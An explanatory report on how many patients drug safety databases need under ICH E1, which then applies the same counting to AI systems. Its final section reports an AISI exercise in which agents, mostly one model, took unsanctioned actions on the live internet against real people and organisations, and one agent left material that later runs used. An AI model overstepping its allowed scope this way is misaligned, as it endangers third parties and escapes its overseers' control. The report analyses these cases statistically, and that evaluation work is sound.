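At the extreme, a treatment may suit only a handful of people. In February 2026, FDA issued a draft framework for therapies tailored to specific genetic defects, including gene editing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the framework covers cases where there are too few patients for a normal trial, or where the first study in people may also be the main evidence for approval. Counting exposed patients is of little use here, because with ten patients and no cases of a harm, the upper limit on its rate is still 26%. The argument for safety has to rest largely on laboratory work and close monitoring of each person treated.

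#### Approval before the data are complete

Regulators can also approve a drug early and require the missing evidence later. Under rules from 2006, the European Union can grant a conditional approval when a drug fills an unmet medical need and the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of less complete data. Most such drugs are for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, though medicines for rare diseases and emergencies also qualify. The approval lasts one year at a time, and the company must complete agreed studies to keep it.

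The American counterpart is accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992. It allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit in a later trial, as BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. This can conflict with E1, which treats a surrogate endpoint as a reason for a larger database. The conflict rarely arises for life-threatening diseases, because E1 does not apply to them. But if a disease is serious and long-lasting but not life-threatening, a company could qualify for early approval and still need to provide more safety data than usual.

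Early approval shifts some of the risk from trial participants to people who buy the drug. If a company treats 300 people before approval and another 1,200 afterwards, it eventually reaches E1's total of 1,500, but a harm that appears among the later patients may already have affected many buyers.

### What approval on one trial means for safety data

A pivotal trial is one of the main studies a company submits to show that its drug works. FDA traditionally expected two. In February 2026, FDA officials Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the default would be one.

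Prasad and Makary's statistical argument concerns effectiveness. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly favour it about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000. They argue that regulators no longer need the second trial to guard against a chance result, because they now know much more about how drugs work and can draw on other evidence. This argument does not address whether enough people have taken the drug to reveal its harms. The article does not give a number of patients for the safety database or mention E1.

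It lists circumstances in which FDA may still require another trial, such as when the drug's mechanism is unclear, the trial has a serious flaw or the result is based on a surrogate endpoint. Reliance on a surrogate endpoint is also one of E1's reasons for a larger database, so the same drug may need both another trial and a larger database.

The policy's standing is uncertain. Both officials have since left FDA, according to Mondaq. The acting commissioner later wrote that FDA publishes its policy in its guidance database, and that an earlier article by the two officials had not communicated FDA policy. Lawyers also disagree about whether FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, makes one trial the default. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of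 Effectiveness* (2026) reads it that way, but Mondaq does not.

The draft mostly restates the safety requirement rather than relaxing it. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers, FDA notes in the draft that approval requires proof of effectiveness and a separate finding that the drug is safe for its intended use. A company could therefore prove its drug effective and still have to collect more safety data. Mondaq also reports that the draft focuses more on safety data than the previous draft, from 2019.

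#### Fewer trials and fewer patients

The worry is that companies will have safety data from fewer patients, because a second trial adds people to the safety database and the alternatives often do not. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) lists the kinds of confirmatory evidence that FDA may accept. Some of these do not involve giving the new drug to anyone, such as knowledge of the drug's mechanism, results from other drugs in its class and records of how the disease develops without treatment.

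Suppose a company plans two trials with 500 people on the drug in each, and another 500 have taken it in earlier studies. The company would meet E1's total of 1,500, but dropping one trial would leave it 500 people short.

Deva Puranam, a former quality executive at the drug company Viatris, raised a broader version of this concern. He warned of approvals based on fragile data and of harm that later regulators would have to deal with under pressure, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. He proposed, among other things, a larger and more diverse single trial. That would keep the number of patients up, because one trial with 1,000 people on the drug adds as many to the total as two with 500 each.

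Defenders of the change can reply that the safety requirements have not changed. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals* says that FDA presents the draft as maintaining the legal standard for approval, and the NEJM article does not lower E1's figures. The practical change may also be small. BioSpace cites an estimate that 66% of the new drugs approved by FDA's main drug centre in 2024 already relied on one trial. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that FDA would probably still want two trials for more common diseases, where E1 is most relevant.

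The reply is correct about the rules, but it omits that some of the patients used to come from the second trial. Without that trial, companies have to recruit some patients for safety alone, which reduces the money and time the policy was meant to save. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

The cheapest way to replace the missing patients is a study in which everyone takes the drug. That would restore E1's total but not the lost comparison with a control group. Suppose each trial in the example also had 500 people on placebo. With both trials, the company would have about an 89% chance of detecting a harm that the drug raised from 1% to 3%. With one trial, the chance would be about 62%, however many people took the drug in studies without a control group. A reviewer should therefore check both whether the company reached the total and how many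 of the 1,500 were in controlled trials.

Prasad and Makary also mention an FDA initiative to collect data on all drugs after approval. Japan's lower total in E1 is a precedent for accepting fewer patients before approval in exchange for such data. Prasad and Makary do not say what individual companies would have to collect, or whether they could submit a smaller safety database in return.

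## Checking approved drugs against the numbers

Two audits of European approvals show that most companies that develop long-term medicines for common diseases meet E1's figures, while those that develop medicines for rare diseases usually fall far short. Missing data explain most of the apparent fall in compliance with the six-month figure in the later audit, from 82% of long-term medicines to 54%.

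### How the audits counted people

Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 200 medicines that the European Union approved from 2000 to 2010, and Bouwman and colleagues examined 498 from 2011 to 2023. The audits covered all new active substances approved through the centralised procedure, in which a single decision allows a medicine to be sold throughout the EU. Both audits included medicines that companies later withdrew.

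The numbers came from the public assessment reports that EMA issues for each medicine. The researchers counted everyone who had received at least one dose, including healthy volunteers, and classified each medicine by how long patients were meant to take it. For long-term medicines, they also looked for the number of people treated for at least six months and at least 12 months. Some totals in Bouwman and colleagues' text disagree with their tables, so the counts here are from the tables.

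Both audits set the minimum total at 1,000 people instead of E1's figure of about 1,500, which makes compliance look better than it was. In the later audit, 84% of long-term medicines for common diseases had a total of at least 1,000. The group's lower quartile was 1,523, so only about three-quarters reached E1's figure.

Other features of the audits make compliance look worse. Duijnhoven et al. and Bouwman et al. both give HIV drugs as an example of long-term medicines, but E1 does not cover drugs for life-threatening diseases, so some medicines that fell short may have been outside its scope. E1 also let companies in the European Union submit their one-year data after approval, so a company could follow the guideline and still fail the audits' one-year test.

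Neither audit checked E1's conditions on dose or study design, so a medicine could pass even if many people in its longer-term cohorts had taken less than the dose proposed for sale.

### How many people took each kind of medicine

An orphan medicine is one officially designated for a rare disease. In the earlier audit, the median total was 1,708 people for non-orphan medicines and 438 for orphan medicines. The non-orphan figure is not much higher than the median of 1,480 for successful British applications in the late 1980s. The table gives the figures from the later audit. Its cancer and vaccine groups overlap with the others.

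| Medicines approved 2011 to 2023 | Number of medicines | Median total | Middle half of the medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-orphan, all | 322 | 1,787 | 781 to 3,351 |
| Non-orphan, long-term use | 154 | 2,253 | 1,523 to 3,662 |
| Non-orphan, intermediate use | 86 | 798 | 520 to 1,757 |
| Non-orphan, short-term use | 82 | 2,038 | 807 to 6,110 |
| Orphan, all | 176 | 333 | 139 to 648 |
| Orphan, long-term use | 101 | 270 | 121 to 588 |
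| Cancer | 149 | 588 | 374 to 1,114 |
| Vaccines | 29 | 9,772 | 4,552 to 16,689 |

These differences in database size greatly affect what doctors can know when a medicine goes on sale. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, a database of 2,253 people has a 90% chance of including at least one case, compared with 24% for a database of 270. Both figures assume that everyone took the medicine for long enough for the harm to occur.

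Cancer medicines have small databases partly because many treat rare cancers. About 41% of the cancer medicines in the later audit were orphan medicines. Most non-orphan medicines for intermediate use (more than a month but not long-term) were also for cancer. E1 does not apply to most of these drugs.

The size of a database shows only how hard researchers looked for harms, so large vaccine databases don't confirm that vaccines can be considered safe, although Bouwman and colleagues treat them as if they do. Wyeth tested RotaShield on 10,054 infants, slightly more than the median for vaccines in this audit, and withdrew it about a year after approval.

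The median also varied by type of approval. It was 1,349 people for medicines with a standard approval, 487 for those with a conditional approval, and 215 for those approved under exceptional circumstances, a route used when full data may never be obtainable.

### Are databases getting smaller?

The median for all medicines in the later audit was about 1,900 people in 2011 but generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Much of this decline reflects a change in the kinds of medicine companies develop. Orphan medicines made up 20% of approvals in the earlier audit and 35% in the later one. They tend to have small databases, so their growing share lowers the overall median even if companies test each kind of medicine on as many people as before.

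Between the two audits, the share of medicines tested on fewer than 1,000 people rose from 37% to 50%. It rose from 27% to 32% among non-orphan medicines and from 79% to 84% among orphan medicines. If orphan medicines had remained at 20% of approvals, the overall share in the later period would have been about 42%. The growth in orphan medicines' share of approvals therefore accounts for roughly 8 of the 13 percentage points.

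This estimate is approximate because the audits defined orphan medicines differently. Bouwman and colleagues counted any medicine that had orphan designation when EMA's committee gave its opinion, even if it lost the designation before approval. They also did not report the yearly trend for non-orphan medicines separately. The median for that group was slightly higher in 2011–2023 than in 2000–2010, but it could still have declined since 2016.

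Bouwman and colleagues attribute the smaller databases to more medicines for rare diseases, wider use of conditional approval, and precision medicine, in which companies select patients by a biological marker. Precision medicine could make databases smaller even for common diseases, because a drug for one genetic form of a disease has fewer possible users than a drug for everyone with the disease.

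### Did compliance really fall from 82% to 54%?

Both audits describe the six-month criterion as at least 300 people treated for six months and at least 1,000 people in total. Duijnhoven and colleagues found that 69 of 84 non-orphan long-term medicines met it, or 82%. Bouwman and colleagues report a later figure of 83 of 154, or 54%, and conclude that the share of medicines failing to meet the criterion has risen "from 20% to 46%".

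Two of the 83 medicines had totals below 1,000, so only 81 met both parts of the criterion. This lowers the later figure slightly, to 53%. A far more serious problem is that six-month figures were missing for 57 of the 154 medicines, compared with 6 of 84 in the earlier audit. The 46% counts every medicine with a missing figure as a failure.

Companies may have had six-month data even where the figures are missing. Bouwman and colleagues explain that some assessment reports gave exposure only in patient-years, which cannot be converted into a number of people treated for six months.

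The audits also handled missing numbers differently. If a report gave the number of people treated for 12 months but not for six, Duijnhoven and colleagues used the 12-month number for both. This is cautious because everyone treated for 12 months has also been treated for six, so the substitution can make a medicine look worse than it was but cannot make it look better.

The earlier audit filled in missing six-month figures with 12-month figures. Bouwman and colleagues do not mention doing this, and their tables show that they did not. Six-month figures are missing for 57 medicines and 12-month figures for only 23, so at least 34 medicines had a 12-month figure that could have filled the gap. It is unclear how many of these would have passed, because the published table groups together all medicines with 100 to 1,000 people at 12 months, and the six-month criterion requires 300.

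Leaving out every medicine without a six-month figure reduces the fall in compliance between the two audits from 28 percentage points to between 2 and 5. In the earlier audit, 69 of the remaining 78 medicines complied, or 88%. In the later one, 81 of 97 did, or 84% (86% if the two medicines with small totals are included).

That comparison is still slightly too generous, because some medicines without a six-month figure had totals below 1,000 and would have failed whatever the figure was. The next table lists those as failures, separately from medicines whose result is unknown.

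| Non-orphan long-term medicines | Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2000 to 2010 | Bouwman and colleagues, 2011 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the six-month criterion | 69 | 81 |
| Fell short | 13 | 29 |
| Unknown | 2 | 44 |
| Total | 84 | 154 |
| Possible range of compliance | 82% to 85% | 53% to 81% |

The top of the later range is more plausible than the bottom. All 44 medicines whose compliance is unknown had totals of at least 1,000, and at least 28 had 100 or more people treated for a year. Among medicines with totals that large and a known six-month figure, 95% had at least 300 people at six months, almost the same as the 96% in the earlier audit. If the unknown medicines complied at the same rates, overall compliance fell from about 84% to 80%.

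Most of that remaining fall comes from medicines with small totals, whose share of the group rose from 12% to 16%. Chance could easily produce a difference this size, so the audits are little evidence that companies have become less likely to meet the six-month figure for common diseases.

#### The one-year figure

The one-year results have a similar problem. Compliance appears to have fallen from 80% to 73%, but both audits again required a total of 1,000 people and counted missing data as failures. E1's one-year criterion requires only 100 people. Among medicines with a 12-month figure, 70 of 74 (about 95%) reached 100 people in the earlier audit, and 126 of 131 (about 96%) did in the later one. Few companies seem to have needed Europe's permission to submit one-year data after approval.

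The requirement for a total of 1,000 people affects the results much more for orphan medicines. Bouwman and colleagues report that only 7 of 101 long-term orphan medicines met the one-year criterion. But 35 of the 72 with known figures, almost half, had at least 100 people treated for a year. Of those 35, 28 failed the criterion only because fewer than 1,000 people had taken the medicine in total. E1 explicitly allows smaller numbers when few people have the disease, so this shortfall does not mean that the companies ignored the guideline.

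The six-month results for orphan medicines are worse. Of the 46 with known figures, six had at least 300 people treated for six months, and only one of those also had a total of 1,000.

EMA could make future audits much more reliable by stating in its assessment reports how many people had completed six and 12 months of treatment, as well as the patient-years. Companies would not need to recruit more patients, and doctors could also see how much long-term experience there was with a new medicine.

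### Do medicines with small databases cause more trouble later?

Neither audit found that medicines studied in fewer people before approval were more likely to be withdrawn. By November 2011, six of the 200 medicines in the earlier audit had had their authorisations suspended or withdrawn. These six had been studied in a median of 2,161 people, compared with 1,694 for medicines still on the market. By October 2025, 42 of the 498 medicines in the later audit had been withdrawn, with a median of 1,710 people, compared with 947 for the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

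This is very weak evidence that database size makes no difference, because six withdrawals are too few to reveal anything but an extreme pattern. The earlier audit's test in effect compares each withdrawn medicine with each one still on sale and counts how often the withdrawn one had the smaller database. If size does not matter, that will be the case in about half of the pairs. It would have to be the case in about 84% of them for the test to have an 80% chance of giving a significant result.

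The later audit includes more withdrawals, but companies gave commercial reasons for 41 of the 42. The exception was ingenol mebutate, a skin gel withdrawn after tumours appeared in a long-term trial. Withdrawals for poor sales don't show whether a larger database would have revealed a harm. The reasons also come from the companies' withdrawal letters, and a company with both disappointing sales and a safety concern might mention only the sales.

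Even a larger number of safety withdrawals would be hard to interpret, because companies test medicines for common diseases on more people and then sell them to more people. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 5,000. A medicine with a million users will injure about 200 people, and doctors may notice. A medicine for a rare disease with 2,000 users will probably injure nobody, or one person whose doctor blames the disease. The medicine tested on more people would look more dangerous only because more people took it after approval.

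Regulators may also tolerate a serious harm from the only treatment for a rare disease, but withdraw a painkiller that has many substitutes. Both audits include only approved medicines, so they miss the cases where a large database succeeded by revealing a serious harm that led the regulator to reject the drug.

Counting withdrawals also misses most new risks, because regulators usually respond to them by adding a warning. Downing and colleagues (2017) counted warnings and found safety events for nearly a third of the American drugs they studied, whereas only 3% of the medicines in the earlier European audit were suspended or withdrawn.

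A study comparing database size with safety events of this kind would be much more informative. With 200 medicines, about 64 of them affected, it would have an 80% chance of a significant result if the affected medicine had the smaller database in 62% of pairs, instead of 84%. The researchers would still have to allow for how many people took each medicine and how long it had been on sale.

Bouwman and colleagues conclude too much from the withdrawals. Because only one medicine was withdrawn for safety reasons, they write that risk management plans "have been adequate". These plans, compulsory in the EU for new medicines since 2005, set out a medicine's known and possible risks, what is still unknown, and how the company will study and reduce the risks. Good plans could explain the low number of withdrawals, but so could harms that went unnoticed or led only to warnings. The medicines approved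 in 2023 had been on sale for less than three years, too short a time for some late harms to emerge.

Bouwman and colleagues also mention that 19 medicines were withdrawn in the EU for safety reasons between 2002 and 2011. Comparing that number with their own figure does not show that safety has since improved, because their figure covers only centrally approved medicines from 2011 onwards. Safety problems have had less time to emerge in these medicines than in the older ones that could be withdrawn in the previous decade.

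### Proposals to change the guideline

#### Larger long-term cohorts

Duijnhoven and colleagues proposed following at least 1,000 to 1,500 people for the long term, which would make late harms much easier to detect. If a harm affects 1 user in 500 over a year, E1's cohort of 100 has an 18% chance of including a case, compared with 86% for a cohort of 1,000.

Many companies already treat more than 1,000 people for a year. Among non-orphan long-term medicines with known figures, 34% exceeded this number in the earlier audit and 44% in the later one. The increase could be due to chance, but cohorts of this size are clearly feasible for many common diseases. The proposal would mainly affect the other half or so of companies, some of which would have to make their long-term studies several times larger. With a 30% drop-out rate, a company would have to start treating about 1,430 people to have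 1,000 left after a year.

Duijnhoven and colleagues themselves acknowledge that larger cohorts could delay new medicines, and they think most patients, doctors and companies would not accept the delay. They add that large randomised trials are expensive, and that studies after approval may be better suited to measuring long-term risks.

The objection about delay is weaker for some medicines than for others. A company must already treat 100 people for a year, so treating 1,000 over the same period adds no time if it can recruit them quickly. For a common disease such as high blood pressure, the extra cost may be a bigger obstacle than the time. Recruitment would take much longer for a less common disease. In Europe, a company that now applies with six-month data and submits the one-year data later would also have to wait up to six months longer to apply.

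The objection about cost is strongest for small increases in common illnesses. A cohort of 1,500 would be far too small to detect an effect on heart attacks like the one attributed to rosiglitazone. It would help detect moderately common harms that begin late and rarely occur without the drug. The proposal fills one gap in E1, but companies would still need studies after approval.

#### Studies after approval when the numbers fall short

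Bouwman and colleagues propose two additions to E1. If too few people have taken a medicine in total, the company should carry out studies after approval. If too few have taken it for six or 12 months, the company should study long-term safety using real-world data (information from ordinary care, such as health records). They call both additional requirements but word the first as a recommendation, so it is unclear how binding they want the first to be.

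With a threshold of 1,000 people, the first rule would have applied to 250 of the 498 medicines in the audit. EMA already asks for much of this work case by case, and the proposal would make it a general rule. Of the audited medicines, 82% had some additional safety monitoring in their risk management plans, and 36% had at least one formal commitment to a safety study after approval. Such commitments were more common for medicines tested on fewer than 1,000 people.

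A general rule would make it harder for a company with a small database to avoid further study, but it would not guarantee useful results, because there may be few possible participants. If only 2,000 people have a disease and 300 of them have already taken the medicine in trials, a register of every later patient can add at most 1,700. Adding them would also take years, and those patients would face the unknown risks in the meantime.

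Bouwman and colleagues would also like separate guidelines for different types of product, such as small molecules, vaccines, and cell and gene therapies. This makes sense for a gene therapy given once, since E1 measures how long people take a drug and a single dose may act for years.

#### How far surveillance can replace trial patients

The main argument for leaving E1 unchanged is that post-approval surveillance has improved greatly since 1994. An EU law that took effect in July 2012 allows regulators to require safety studies after approval. Researchers can also search the health records of far more people than any company could enrol in a trial.

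Duijnhoven and colleagues describe weaknesses in both voluntary reports and studies of health records. Voluntary reports work only if a patient or doctor suspects the medicine, which is reasonably likely for a rare reaction but not for a common illness that develops slowly. For example, a heart attack after two years of treatment looks like any other heart attack. Health records can reveal such effects, but studies that use them have the usual biases of observational research.

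Companies have also been slow to do the studies they promised. A review in the United States found that they often made little or no progress on them. EMA's review was more favourable, but it counted starting a study as progress and did not consider how long the company took to finish. A regulator that accepts fewer patients before approval in exchange for later studies therefore needs to set and enforce deadlines for those studies.

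ICH has since agreed on standards for some of this work. Its M14 guideline, completed in September 2025, covers the planning, analysis and reporting of safety studies that use real-world data. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH to implement M14 Guideline for post-marketing safety submissions*, such a study begins with a research question "in response to a safety concern". Under Bouwman and colleagues' proposal, a shortage of patients would instead prompt the study, with or without a particular concern. M14 also warns that real-world data alone may not be enough to answer the question, in which case researchers have to collect more data.

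The two proposals suit different medicines. A company with a drug for a common, mild disease can recruit 1,000 people to take it for a year, and patients lose little by waiting. For a rare and disabling disease, compulsory studies after approval are more realistic, provided the regulator makes sure companies finish them.

### Has ICH opened a revision?

There is no public sign that ICH has begun revising E1. EMA still presents the existing text as the current version, and E1 was not among the four new topics that ICH's Assembly adopted in Madrid in May 2025 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*). That November, ICH announced plans for guidelines on real-world evidence and on efficacy studies of biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols*).

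The Assembly met again in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026. It discussed a long-term plan for ICH's guidelines that will include a new process for choosing topics, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). The new process could give regulators or companies a chance to propose revising E1, but the Swiss regulator's account does not mention a revision.

At its meeting in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026, the Assembly adopted a revised guideline on stability testing, which examines how long medicines keep their quality in storage. GMP Publishing's *ICH* and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* both report this without mentioning E1. GMP Publishing presents the adoption as one of several announcements, so these reports do not completely rule out a decision on E1.

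## Measuring exposure when the product is an AI system

E1 counts patients, and AI systems have no obvious equivalent unit. The developer of a chatbot could count users, conversations or prompts (single messages from a user). An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, and its developer could also count test runs (complete trials on one task) or hours of autonomous work. The choice of unit can change the claimed rate of harm by a factor of thousands, even when the evidence is the same.

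### What corresponds to a patient?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 1,500 conversations of ten prompts each and sees no harmful answer. Suppose also that a typical user has ten conversations a week, and that every conversation carries the same risk. The rule of three then supports all four of these limits:

| Unit | Highest rate of harm the test cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
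| One prompt | 1 in 5,000 |
| One conversation | 1 in 500 |
| One user over a week | 1 in 50 |
| One user over a year | 65% |

A developer who wants to sound reassuring will quote the limit per prompt, but it is the least reliable of the four limits because prompts in the same conversation depend on one another. If a user has drawn the chatbot into a strange role-play by the fifth prompt, the chatbot will read the sixth in that context too. Separate conversations are closer to independent, unless the chatbot remembers earlier ones.

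The user is the closest match to a patient. Users differ in vulnerability, and some harms could build up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for company. Testing 1,500 people in one conversation each could not reveal such a harm, just as a single dose cannot reveal what a drug does after a year. The yearly figure in the table would be too high if the same few people were harmed repeatedly, but a developer could find that out only by following individual users.

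Total hours of work have the same weakness as patient-years when used to measure exposure for agents, though they seem a natural unit because tasks vary so much in length. If 100 agents work for eight hours each and 1,600 agents work for half an hour each, both groups contribute 800 hours. But the half-hour runs can't show what an agent does in its sixth hour, when it may have run out of legitimate ways to finish the task.

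The right unit of exposure depends on the harm. One answer is enough to give a user dangerous instructions, so a rate per conversation is informative for that harm. For harm that builds up, the developer needs to follow users over time. For an agent, the developer needs to report the length of the runs as well as their number. A reader can convert one unit into another only if the developer also publishes how much people use the system.

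### Why repeating a prompt adds so little

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and most agents, usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A tester can collect a large number of answers with little effort by running one prompt hundreds of times.

If 1% of the prompts people send in ordinary use always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, a developer who tests 1,500 different prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, is almost certain to include some of the bad ones. If the developer instead draws 15 prompts and runs each 100 times, the total is still 1,500 runs, but the chance of including a bad prompt is only 14%. If none of the 15 is bad, all 1,500 runs will be harmless. The upper limit on the share of bad prompts is then 18%, not the 0.2% that the rule of three gives when each run is counted as a separate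 prompt. A drug company would make the same mistake if it gave 15 patients 100 doses each and reported that 1,500 patients had taken the drug.

Real prompts are seldom so clear-cut, and repeated runs usually add some information. Statisticians measure the overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if runs of the same prompt always agree. With k runs of each prompt:

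Effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At 100 runs per prompt, even a ρ of 0.1 reduces 1,500 runs to the equivalent of about 138 independent ones. New prompts are therefore far more useful than repeats for estimating a rate across ordinary use. Repeats are still useful for measuring how likely one prompt is to cause harm.

### Failure-free quotas for software

Engineers have faced similar problems with the software that shuts down reactors and controls aircraft. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only when something calls on it, such as an emergency shutdown, each level has a range of acceptable failure probabilities per demand, which *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out. Annex D of the standard's seventh part covers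 judging existing software by its record in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how many demands in a row the software must handle without failing:

| Level | Failure probability per demand must be below | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
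| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

These figures follow from the rule of three. A quota of 1,500 failure-free runs, borrowed from E1, would satisfy the second level but not the third. For software that works continuously, the limits apply per hour and the quotas are much harder to meet, ranging from 300,000 failure-free hours (34 years) to 300 million.

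Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they found Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers wanted to claim a level just by entering their operating hours. That generally does not work, because the calculation requires a constant chance of failure, independent uses, detection of every failure, and future inputs with exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones.

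A record of safe use may not carry over to a new customer whose inputs differ even slightly. Some software stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records usually leave this mode out, so if a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail despite its clean record. In much the same way, a chatbot with many clean conversations on record would still fail if a new user entered a phrase that bypasses its safeguards.

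The software must also return to a known starting state after each use. Many shutdown systems do this, but an agent may leave files or messages that it can find in a later run, which is then not a fresh trial.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". These positions are compatible, and both leave room for a quota at lower levels of reliability.

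#### When the test would take a million years

Quotas are impractical for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

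Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the billion-mission target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini published a similar analysis in 1993. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers for the view that testing alone faces significant obstacles from SIL 2 upwards.

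Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because real-time control systems do not work that way, but chatbots come closer. A conversation that a person spreads over an evening may take minutes to simulate, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. Deciding whether each output was correct can still take longer than producing it, a bottleneck that Butler and Finelli also identified.

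### Miles as the unit of exposure

The best-known quota of this kind is for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If deaths did occur, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, to estimate the rate to within 20%. That would take the same fleet 400 years.

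Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate self-driving cars' safety from fatal crashes before the cars went on sale. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to set a useful upper limit on their rates.

Ten years later, one company has almost reached the first figure. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. An earlier Waymo update reported more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet should have passed 275 million in early July. The total covers cities where Waymo runs its ride-hailing service, so most of this exposure came after release.

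The company has not met the quota, however, because there were deaths during those miles. According to *Data*, an Arizona news report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. RAND's benchmark counts this death, though few people would blame the Waymo for it, because the benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, just as E1 counts adverse drug events regardless of cause. After one death, a company needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, about 580 million.

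The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, and its human benchmark relies on police reports, which miss some crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of crashes that a driver would normally report to the police was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

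The institute could calculate a rate only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other companies must report crashes but not comparable mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether ten crashes are many or few. Similarly, when AI developers publish incidents without the number of conversations or agent runs, readers can't tell how frequent those incidents are.

### A current example: 122 runs

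In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of these runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine affected runs must have used Mythos 5.

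| What is counted | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | Below 7% (one-sided) |
| Models with at least one affected run | 2 of 7 | 29% | Not meaningful, since AISI did not draw the models at random |

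If all 122 runs had been clean, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.5%. That is a weak assurance for an agent that a company might run thousands of times a day.

The overall 8% figure depends heavily on the mix of models. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the same behaviour would have produced about 26 affected runs. Without Mythos 5, the count would have been 1 in 79.

The intervals in the table come from an exact method. The formula in most introductory textbooks (the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) doesn't work with counts this small. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it puts the rate between −3% and 8%. For the five models with no affected runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that 44 runs had proved the behaviour never happens. Reports of small AI evaluations should use an exact interval or a similar method designed for small counts.

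Even the exact intervals are too narrow here, because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that agents in later runs found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as mainly one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. At the extreme, that agent's run could have led to the other eight affected Mythos 5 runs, which would leave only two independent cases in the whole exercise. The comparison between models is also affected. If the runs had been independent, chance would have produced a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time, but because they were not, the gap is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

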